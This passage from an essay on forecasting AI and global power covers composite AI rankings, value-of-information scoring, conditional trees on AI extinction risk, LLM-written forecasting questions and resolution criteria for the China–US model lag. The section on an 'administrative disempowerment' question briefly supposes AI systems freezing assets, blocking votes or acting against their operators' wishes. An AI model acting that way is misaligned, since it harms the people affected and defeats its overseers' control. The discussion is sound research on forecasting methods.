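The simple average puts Virtually Integrated, the world of friendly relations with China, far ahead, but only because of the remote work predictor. Without that predictor, it drops to last. The median, which limits the effect of extreme values, gives the close contest that Page and colleagues described.

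The crowd was right that remote work would surge. In CSET's later results the actual departure was 1.6, the largest of the 16, though it may cover a different quarter. With 1.6 in place of 5.2, Virtually Integrated would average only 0.1 and fall behind Tense Economic-Security Balance. But the surge came from the pandemic and had little to do with relations between Washington and Beijing, so even an accurate forecast of the metric was a poor guide to the scenario. Anyone combining indicators should decide whether to use a median or a cap on extreme values before seeing the forecasts, because afterwards they could choose whichever gives the answer they want.

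### Rankings of AI power

Many organisations go further than Foretell and combine dozens of indicators into a single score for each country, known as a composite indicator. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre. It sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. It recommends checking how the indicators relate to one another before weighting them, then testing how much the result depends on the maker's choices. The handbook lists eight ways to set weights, including statistical techniques and public opinion, and compares the rankings that different methods produce for an index of technological achievement.

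How scores are combined matters as much as how they are weighted. If country A scores 90 for computing power and 10 for talent, and country B scores 50 and 45, the ordinary average puts A ahead by 50 to 47.5. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, puts B ahead by 47 to 30 because a high score makes up for a low one less than it does in the ordinary average. The right choice depends on whether a country with plenty of chips but few engineers counts as powerful, which can't be settled statistically.

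The *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* from Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is a prominent example. Stanford has also presented it under the title *Global AI Power Rankings*. The 2024 edition combined 42 indicators for 36 countries, using default weights from a panel of experts, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), although users can change them. For the 2025 edition, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, refined and streamlined the set of indicators. The effect shows in two countries' places, which Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) and Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) report:

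| Edition | Year of the data | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 3rd | 4th |
| 2025 | 2023 | 6th | 7th |
| 2025 | 2024 | 5th | 3rd |

In Stanford's AI ranking, the United Kingdom either fell two places or rose one between 2023 and 2024, depending on which edition is used for its 2023 rank. Stanford published notes on the changes, but those notes alone wouldn't have fixed a question about whether the country would keep its third place. A question about a ranking should take both years from the same edition. It would be better to ask about one of the underlying numbers, such as private investment in AI.

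Such reversals happen easily when scores are close. In the 2025 edition the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59, South Korea 17.24 and the United Kingdom 16.64. Modest changes to the weights are unlikely to remove an American lead of more than 40 points, but could easily swap South Korea and the United Kingdom. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own tests, where the choice of weights and averaging method mattered most for a few countries, particularly in the middle of the table.

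Andrea Saltelli, one of the handbook's main authors, has argued that without rigorous tests of this kind an index can be "constructed to tell any story". *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries' preparedness for the possibility of conscious AI, quotes the remark and reports such tests. Small changes to the weights barely altered the ranking. An extreme change moved ten jurisdictions into different tiers, even though the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.957. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a particular country's position is stable.

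Defining power differently can change even the top of a ranking. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, ranks China first and the United States tenth in building the strongest AI economy. Taiwan News reports that India ranks below 16th in the Observer's Global AI Index, while Stanford ranks it third. One response is to publish no overall ranking. The trade association WITSA does this, according to its *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development*, and instead gives each economy a score in seven areas and a combined development score.

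Governments also have a reason to game rankings. Stanford's 2024 edition counted AI laws passed and AI journal articles, and a government seeking a higher rank could produce more of both without making its country stronger. WITSA tries to limit this by counting what economies have built rather than announced. Page and colleagues acknowledge that people might likewise submit dishonest forecasts to push policy in the direction they want, but think the risk is generally too small to outweigh the benefits. That risk would probably grow if governments began acting on the scores.

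### Do large departures survive the technical choices?

Page and colleagues defend against most of these objections by focusing only on big changes, which should not depend on debatable details such as the projection method or the weights.

The defence works for rising tension, where every possible weighting gave a score of zero or more and the later results agreed. It also works for the 2019 fall in trade, which was one and a half times the width of the interval. It fails for the choice between the two high-tension worlds, which depended on a difference of 0.2, and for remote work, where the departure was enormous and the problem was including it at all. A sensible check is to recalculate the result with several plausible sets of weights, and again with each indicator left out in turn. If the answer changes, the combined score should not settle the question, and the separate indicators are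 more informative.

Weighting the indicators doesn't help when people disagree about whether a rise in one of them is good or bad. In a later project, CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, and divided them into those who expected it to improve and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. Nearly half of the optimists believed that a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship, while none of the others did. In an index, many of the optimists would therefore count rising revenue at the big technology companies as a good sign, while the others would count it as neutral or bad. The two groups need to agree on the direction of each indicator, or record that they can't, before anyone makes a forecast.

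## Picking the questions whose answers would change minds

A question may change nobody's mind even when both sides agree which way its indicator points. For example, the middle version of the claim about companies is that they will win a larger share of their disputes with governments over AI models. Someone could ask whether the five largest American technology companies will spend more on data centres in 2027 than in 2026. Company accounts would settle this, but spending will probably rise whether or not the companies are winning their disputes, so a "yes" would be weak evidence for the claim.

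### Bayes' rule and a pair of questions

As a made-up example, suppose an analyst gives the claim a 40% chance and is choosing between two questions that resolve at the end of 2027. One is the spending question above. The other, the reversal question, is whether any government will lift a restriction on an AI model after its maker refuses to change the model. She thinks the spending question has a 90% chance of resolving "yes" if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. For the reversal question, her estimates are 70% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false.

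Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a new belief:

belief after "yes" = (0.4 × chance of "yes" if true) ÷ (0.4 × chance of "yes" if true + 0.6 × chance of "yes" if false)

For the reversal question, this is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.12) = 70%. If the answer is "no", she uses the chances of a "no", 30% and 80%, and gets 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.48) = 20%.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
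|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Spending | 84% | 43% | 25% |

A "no" to the spending question would lower her belief by 15 points, but she thinks a "no" has only a 16% chance.

In the Edge class, Tetlock suggested comparing how likely events are under each side's view. For the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the columnist Bret Stephens opposed, that means asking how likely certain events are if Stephens is right and if he is wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 3.5 for a "yes" to the reversal question and about 1.1 for a "yes" to the spending question.

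The ratio doesn't reflect how likely the event is, though. An event with a 0.7% chance if the claim is true and a 0.2% chance if it is false also has a ratio of 3.5, and its occurrence would also raise the analyst's belief to 70%. But she would need about 250 such questions to expect one "yes".

### Value of information

Value of information takes both things into account. It measures how much, on average, learning a question's answer would change one's belief in the broader claim. One way to calculate it starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits for someone who is certain to 1 bit for someone at 50%:

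entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At 40%, the analyst has 0.971 bits of uncertainty. The reversal question would leave her with 0.881 bits after a "yes" and 0.722 after a "no", which average 0.786 when weighted by the chance of each answer. It would therefore reduce her uncertainty by an average of 0.971 − 0.786 = 0.185 bits. The spending question would leave her with 0.957 bits on average, a reduction of 0.014.

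The Forecasting Research Institute uses a formula that looks different, in the technical appendix to its 2024 report on conditional trees. It measures the distance between the old belief and the new one with a standard statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then averages over the two answers:

distance = new × log₂(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log₂((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

value of information = chance of "yes" × distance after "yes" + chance of "no" × distance after "no"

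For the reversal question, the distances are 0.265 and 0.132, so the value is 0.4 × 0.265 + 0.6 × 0.132 = 0.185 bits, the same as before. The two methods always give the same average, but they can differ on individual answers. A "yes" to the reversal question has a distance of 0.265 bits but reduces entropy by only 0.090 bits. A "yes" to the spending question slightly increases entropy, because it moves the analyst's probability closer to 50%. A footnote in the institute's report mistakenly equates the two measures for a single answer, but this doesn't affect the report's averages.

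Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so the institute also reports the percentage of maximum value of information. The maximum is the entropy of the person's starting belief, which is the value of a question that would settle the claim completely. The reversal question scores 0.185 ÷ 0.971 = 19%, and the spending question scores 1.4%. The adjustment matters when people's starting beliefs are far apart, because the maximum is only 0.025 bits for a person who gives a claim a 0.25% chance but 0.66 bits for a person who gives it 17%.

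### Conditional trees

The institute used this measure to test whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. The broad claim was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

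Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They then assumed the event had happened and named another that could happen by about 2050, and often a third by 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of events in order with the probability of extinction updated at each step. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

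The institute's staff turned the interviews into 75 questions but left the rules for a few unfinished. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI would cause extinction, spent about a minute on each question and then about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. They also rated ten AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, which the institute chose mainly for their large numbers of users.

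Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that if the two kinds were equally good, chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in 40). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the institute did not count that difference as significant (p = .10).

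The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions. Most of them were in the final survey because they had scored well in an earlier round, partly with the same eight forecasters, while the website questions had been chosen only for their popularity. The institute also picked one interview question at random from the low scorers, about AI systems buying goods on their own. It scored 0.02% of the maximum, below most of the website questions. Filtering may explain part of the interview questions' advantage, and anyone could filter website questions without interviewing experts.

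Even the best scores were low. The top question, about both AI systems killing more than a million people and an ineffective global response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, and the best website question scored 0.28%.

### The administrative disempowerment question

Among the questions due by 2030, the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 worried experts ranked the same one first. The institute called it the "administrative disempowerment warning shot", and it bears directly on who holds power. The interviewee who suggested it had imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of public administration, for instance through a blacklist, and an inadequate response. The question resolves "yes" if AI systems do any one of these things in some country by 2030:

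| Action | Threshold | Institute's point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | At least 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 |
| Stop people voting in a national election in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of citizens of voting age | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
| Restrict travel or movement | More than 3% of residents for three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
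| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Legally bar people from some housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex-offender register |

Some thresholds are harder to reach than others. If every frozen British account had a different owner, the owners would make up about 1.2% of the population, so a freeze on that scale would pass the 1% mark if it lasted a year. The No Fly List would have to grow more than a hundredfold to pass 3%. Whether frozen assets lead to a "yes" could therefore depend less on how many people were affected than on whether software or bank staff made the decisions, and the rules leave unclear how much human approval is allowed before an AI system no longer counts as "responsible". The question also leaves out the inadequate response that was part of the original idea, although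 the minimum durations partly make up for this.

The question would need more work before it could test a claim about AI and global power, because it would resolve "yes" no matter who gained power. A government that used AI to cut a province off the internet would gain power over its citizens. If banks' fraud-detection software froze the accounts, companies would hold the power. If an AI system acted against its operators' wishes, neither governments nor companies would have gained any. This difference hardly matters to someone worried about extinction, who may find all three cases alarming. Someone testing whether AI strengthens states should count only restrictions that a public authority ordered, and ask forecasters to rate the new version.

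Both groups gave a question about an AI arms race low scores, 0.26% and 0.37% of the maximum, because a "yes" would hardly change their estimates of the chance of extinction. The answer might still help show whether there is a race.

### How far to trust the ratings

With eight raters, one person can decide a ranking. The superforecasters' average score for the administrative question was 3.55% of the maximum, mostly because one of them scored 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of this person's 0.1% estimate came from cases in which the event happens. The others gave the event an 18% chance on average, but it barely changed their estimates of extinction risk.

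Without that one answer, the question would average about 0.5%, and the advantage would shrink from ninefold to roughly sixfold. The institute kept the answer, reasoning that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but no gap between two questions within either group was statistically significant.

The inputs are also guesses. Forecasters often first gave contradictory answers, such as a higher probability for extinction together with the event than for extinction with or without it, and the survey had to prompt them to revise. When seven of the eight answered another survey about seven months later, their average estimate of the probability of extinction had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, although none of the questions had resolved. Two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold, perhaps because of the news or because working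 through scenarios changed their minds. The institute acknowledges that nobody knows whether people are accurate at conditional forecasts, or at forecasts decades ahead.

The two groups found different questions informative, as had the worried and sceptical participants in the institute's 2023 discussions. The question that scored highest with the experts was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that passed tests of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. A question about cheap extinction-level pathogens scored 1.37% with the superforecasters and 0.18% with the experts. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters sceptical, so the study can't show whether profession or opinion explains the difference.

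Guessing what the other side would find informative didn't work well either. In the first round, the institute asked colleagues who knew the experts' views to stand in for them, but the colleagues' rankings did not predict well what the experts later said, especially for questions due by 2030.

Another obstacle is the amount of work involved. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a Norwegian defence institute ran a three-year tournament with 240 questions using less than half of one researcher's annual work, most of it spent writing the questions. Conditional trees add interviews and surveys to that step. The institute suggests writing only one or two questions per interview and handing some of the work to language models.

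### Cheaper versions with language models

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tried the language-model approach on 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting site where prices serve as probabilities. For each one, eight models read up to ten news articles and wrote a narrower question that should resolve within about 30 days. Another model decided the answers, and human checkers agreed with it 93% of the time. Dai and colleagues then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after each answer became known, using the same distance formula as the institute, instead of asking anyone for conditional probabilities.

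The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question, about as much as the invented spending question. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, and picking the most informative moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. However, scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), and the study had to use models whose training ended before the events in question, so newer models will probably do better.

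Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. One Polymarket question was whether thieves' haul from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. Five models proposed questions that an arrest would settle, and when police arrested two suspects the market jumped, so those questions scored 0.135 bits. Another model's question required a suspect to be arrested and charged. A charge wasn't necessarily worse evidence, since it implies an arrest, but the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests, and that question scored 0.002 bits. Someone writing questions about AI and power should likewise look for the earliest event that would reveal the relevant information.

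Early news can be weak evidence, though. GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were often about public announcements, which moved the market but did little to help other forecasters predict the final outcome. Leaders' talk of "joint guardrails" may be similarly weak evidence. The answers to Claude's questions were more useful. When Dai and colleagues gave them to three other models, those models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

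Other news can move market prices just as a question resolves, and we see only one of each question's possible answers, so this method can measure a model's average but not the value of any single question. It also needs an active market on the broad claim, which most claims about global power lack.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model write three to five narrower questions for each of 500 larger ones, and forecasts on the larger questions improved. But the research for the narrower questions was done two days later, so more recent news may explain some of the gain. Neither study repeats the institute's interviews, and no larger version with human experts seems to have appeared by late 2026.

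### An afternoon with two people who disagree

Two people can use the same idea with a spreadsheet and a colleague to keep time. Suppose Ana gives the claim about companies and governments a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%.

Ana and Ben should start by finding out what kind of disagreement they have. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If Ana and Ben differ over what counts as winning a dispute, they need to amend the definition, but no forecast will help if they differ over whether companies ought to win.

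After half an hour on that, each spends about 45 minutes alone listing events that could happen by the end of 2027 and would change their mind. Each event should have at least a 10% chance of happening, because the institute's interviewers found that people tend to propose dramatic, improbable ones. The colleague can help by asking open questions and leaving silences for them to fill. A language model can add candidates with little effort, but Ana and Ben should rate the events themselves.

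They then pool their lists and choose about six events. For each one, both privately write down the chance of a "yes", their belief after a "yes" and their belief after a "no". The institute's interviewers didn't ask for the chance of a "yes" and later wished they had. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends numbers like these as a way of making people's fuzzy models of the world easier to read. The spreadsheet should check that the two later beliefs, weighted by their chances, average out to the current one. For the reversal question, the result might be:

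| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief now | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of "yes" | 44% | 18% |
| Belief after "yes" | 82% | 56% |
| Belief after "no" | 43% | 12% |
| Value of information | 0.12 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Percentage of maximum | 12% | 15% |

Ana and Ben are 40 points apart now. A "yes" would narrow the gap to 26 points and a "no" to 31.

The answers to some questions would push Ana and Ben further apart. One such question is whether the US Congress will require government approval before companies release powerful models. If it did, Ben would see governments winning and drop to 10%, while Ana would suspect that the largest companies had written the law to keep out smaller rivals and rise to 70%. The gap would grow to 60 points. The institute calls the expected narrowing of a disagreement the "value of discrimination", which is negative when two people can expect to end up further apart.

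A fair way to choose is to rank the questions by the lower of the two people's percentages, so that neither can fill the list with questions that only they find informative. The top two or three are enough for an afternoon, preferably ones whose answers depend on different causes, because answers that tend to occur together can't be counted as separate evidence.

Ana and Ben then date and sign their numbers. Tetlock wanted opposing camps of famous commentators to make promises like this, and said that anyone who lost on the agreed questions and still refused to change their mind would "look somewhat foolish". If the reversal question resolves "yes" and Ben is still at 20%, he should at least be able to say which of his estimates was wrong.

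## Writing and checking the resolution criteria

Even after agreeing on their questions, Ana and Ben could disagree in 2028 about whether a government had really lifted a restriction on an AI model. Resolution criteria are meant to prevent such disputes, but they can take a lot of work to write. As an example, this section goes through four drafts of criteria for the claim that China will catch up with the United States in AI. Each draft has a fault that a careful reader could find before anyone makes a forecast.

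### Draft one: "Will China catch up with the United States in AI by the end of 2027?"

Stanford HAI reported in its 2026 AI Index that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had closed almost completely. Business Today (2026), citing the same report, adds that models from the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

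A month later, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimated that the model, the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI finds that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. On the day the draft question opened, one person could resolve it "yes" and another "no" without either making a mistake.

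Ambiguous wording can make even small questions hard to resolve. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "restaurant" and "sells" meant, and the arbiter was still unsure after ruling.

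"Catch up" could mean matching the best American model for a week, staying level for a year, or pulling ahead. The size of the gap is also unclear, because some sources give it as a percentage, and these percentages can't be compared when each depends on a different scale. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's March figure was lower.

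The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to interpret when measured as a lag in time. The lag is the number of days since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model, and "catching up" means cutting it to zero, or to some number that the person making the claim accepts. The rule is to replace any word that two honest readers could interpret differently.

### Draft two: "Will the best Chinese model have any lag behind American models at the end of 2027?"

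This draft doesn't say which models count. *Best practices for question writing*, part of a dictionary of AI forecasting questions, calls this fault underspecification. Its example is a question that resolves "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that speech-recognition software makes fewer errors than people. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better in some domains and worse in most others.

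For AI models, several decisions can change the answer:

- Unreleased models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, warns that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. Outsiders can't check those, so a question should count only models that the public can use.
- Announcement or release. Epoch's data give 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 model and 16 April 2025 as its release date, almost four months later.
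- Which release. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and published its weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it, on 4 November. An American model had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag is 52 days by one date and 64 by the other.
- Open or closed weights. Comparisons of open with closed models often stand in for comparisons of China with America, but Amazon's Ergo is open and American, while Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through a paid interface.
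- Nationality. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British.

Resolution criteria should name the cases that count and include a sentence excluding each case that someone could reasonably but wrongly expect to count.

### Draft three: "On 31 December 2027, will a public Chinese model score as high as every public American model on a leading benchmark?"

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. This draft fails if the benchmark becomes too easy, as some of CAISI's results from April 2026 show:

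| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Moving software between programming languages | 44% | 78% |

A question based on PUMaC would have resolved "yes" at once. When both models solve nearly everything, the test has no room left to show a difference between them. CAISI gets round this by treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions of unequal difficulty, a method called item response theory:

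chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Item response theory estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from all the results, so hard tasks can separate models that easy ones can't. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

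The choice of tests also matters. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI, which committed to its list of tests before seeing results and included some that are not public, found a gap of eight months. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later, the British and American governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Any single domain could therefore give a misleading answer about AI in general.

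An index that combines many tests is safer, but its publisher may revise it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions, so Raschka used its separate Progress Index to compare models over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to judging all past models on one set of benchmarks because every benchmark is a product of its era. A fixed set makes scores comparable but eventually saturates. A reasonable compromise is to use the index version current on a stated day, provided it scores every model the question needs.

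Scores can also change without a new version. Epoch gives o3 146.76 in one table and 147.06 in another. Question writers should therefore specify the day when someone will save a copy of the data.

The criteria should also define a tie. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, Qwen3-Max scored 145.28, with a confidence interval from 139.81 to 153.20. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.99, with an interval from 151.50 to 159.37. If overlapping intervals counted as a tie, China would already have caught up, even though its model scored almost nine points lower.

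### When the source disappears

CAISI could stop publishing its comparison. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and a later administration could withdraw that instruction. If the comparison stops, the usual remedy is to annul the question, but this can reward dishonest forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives China a 30% chance of catching up. She thinks Washington would be embarrassed by the result, so the chance that it stops publishing is 50% if China catches up and 10% if it doesn't. Annulled questions earn no score, so only the published cases matter to her:

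- China catches up and the comparison appears: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- China doesn't catch up and the comparison appears: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

She maximizes her expected score by reporting 0.15 ÷ 0.78 = 19%, although she believes the probability is 30%. In the dictionary's more extreme example, anyone asked whether the world will end in 2024 should answer with the lowest number allowed, because nobody would be alive to collect the reward for a higher one if it did.

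A fall-back source under different ownership mostly solves the problem for China. Platforms can also let people forecast whether a question will be annulled. Gil describes a prediction market, Augur, that sells contracts that pay out if a question proves invalid. This gives traders a reason to find flaws early, although scammers profited from an old version by deliberately creating invalid questions. The rule from this draft is to write down what happens if the measure saturates, changes or disappears.

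### Draft four: "Will the lag be 90 days or less on 31 December 2027?"

The threshold looks sensible beside the published estimates of the lag:

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | Average, 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 2 months |
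| CAISI, using its own tests | The same | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Mozilla also puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

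The result of converting a gap in points into months depends on the growth rate used. Epoch measured the 2026 gap as four months and also as eight points on its index. It found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The frontier may have risen faster in 2026, but a question that used the older rate would get a different answer from Epoch's four months.

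Raschka's two figures show that the draft question's answer depends too much on the day it is checked. The lag grew from 64 to 93 days because time passed without a better Chinese open-weight model. The question would have resolved "yes" on 30 November, when the lag was exactly 90 days, and "no" on 1 December. A lag measured on one day rises by a day every day, then drops when a stronger Chinese model comes out, so the answer may depend on whether a company launches before or after Christmas. Averaging the lags measured on the last day of each month removes most of this sensitivity to timing.

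### Placing the lines

The dictionary calls a badly placed threshold "failed parameter tuning". One example is the question of whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020, although thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting. Another is the question of when machines could do 100% of jobs. The answer could be very different for 99.999%, because a few unusual jobs, such as underwater basket weaving, may be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

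The entropy of a question's answer, which measures our uncertainty about it, limits how much we can expect to learn from it about a claim. That limit is 1 bit for a question with a 50% chance of "yes", 0.29 bits at 95%, and 0.08 bits at 99%. An uncertain question can still be uninformative, though. Whether the lag will be an even number of days is almost perfectly uncertain, but we would learn nothing about China from the answer.

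To place the lines, a question writer can privately ask five or so people for three numbers: their middle estimate of the lag, a low value they think it has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The middle lines go near the typical middle estimate and the outer lines near the extremes. If the answers resembled the published estimates, lines at 60, 120, 180 and 240 days would be reasonable.

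Several lines also make scoring fairer. Suppose the average lag turns out to be 130 days, and two forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Lag of at most | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 15% | 2% | No |
| 120 days | 45% | 5% | No |
| 180 days | 70% | 20% | Yes |
| 240 days | 85% | 45% | Yes |
| Average Brier score | 0.08 | 0.24 | |

Forecaster B thought the lag was more likely than not to exceed 240 days, which was badly wrong. Yet on the 60-day threshold alone, B would have beaten A, with a score of 0.0004 against A's 0.0225 (lower is better).

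With a numerical range, forecasters give a whole distribution instead of four points on it. Metaculus advises making the range just wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside it, and leaving an end open if there is even a small chance that the value will fall beyond it. The lag can't go below zero, so only the top end should stay open. Beginners may find four percentages easier to give than a distribution.

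Asking the same question about several dates, such as 2027, 2028 and 2030, can also separate people who think China will catch up slowly from people who think it never will. The earliest question resolves while people are still debating the issue.

Metaculus recommends closing a question just before a scheduled event decides it. A question about a yearly average should instead close before the first measurement, because each month's figure makes up a twelfth of the answer, and by November forecasters would already know most of it.

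### The finished question

The title is "On average, how many days will the best Chinese AI model trail American models in 2027?" The criteria are:

- On the last day of each month in 2027, take the Chinese model with the highest score and find the first day on which the public could use an American model with an equal or higher score. The lag is the number of days since then, or zero if no American model has matched it. The answer is the average of the twelve lags.
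- A model counts from the day when anyone can use it through an app, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Announcements and private tests don't count.
- The headquarters of the developer's parent company on 1 January 2027 decides its nationality. Hong Kong counts as China.
- The source is the version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index that is current on 31 January 2028, and the organisers save a copy that day. If that version lacks a needed score, use the newest earlier version that has them all. If there is none, use Epoch's index. Annul the question only if neither can supply the scores.
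- Compare the scores themselves and ignore margins of error.
- Forecasters give the probability that the average will be at most 60, 120, 180 and 240 days. Forecasting closes on 30 January 2027 at 23:59 UTC.

### Clear questions that miss the point

Even clear criteria can resolve a question in a way nobody intended, which the dictionary calls a spurious resolution. Its example, adapted from a real tournament question, is about an incident causing loss of life in the South China Sea. The question was meant to be about conflict, but a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have resolved it "yes". "Will a Chinese model top a global AI ranking?" would also have resolved "yes" in 2026, when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took first place for agentic coding (writing software largely on its own). Bloomberg Intelligence still put Chinese models 6% behind overall.

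A market can also resolve "no" even though the event happened. Gil describes one on a North Korean missile launch where the rules required confirmation from the US Defense Department, which declined to give it.

A trivial pathway is a cause that settles the question but has little to do with its subject. The dictionary's example is a question about how efficiently the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would learn in 2020. The answer depended mainly on whether OpenAI chose to build another player. A company's decision about what to publish is the equivalent for the China question. According to a report linked by EconoTimes, a document attributed to DeepSeek ties the company's releases to how its models compare with rivals. If such a policy kept the strongest Chinese models private, the measured lag could grow while the real lag shrank.

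EconoTimes also links to a report that American limits on computing power could push Z.AI's next model from November into 2027. A delay caused by a chip shortage would be evidence about the two countries' abilities, so it shouldn't be dismissed as a trivial way for the question to resolve. A companion question about whether a major Chinese developer will withhold a finished model would help distinguish such a delay from a decision not to release.

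### Checking before release

Someone who didn't write the question should look for flaws in its criteria. They should describe one scenario in which the rules give "yes" but everyone agrees the answer should be "no", and another in which the rules give "no" but everyone agrees it should be "yes". According to Gil, Polymarket has paid bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in its criteria. The reviewer should also ask whether anybody could profit by changing the outcome. When a market asked how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more.

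The stories become a list of awkward cases, and the question writer rules on each:

| Awkward case | Ruling |
|---|---|
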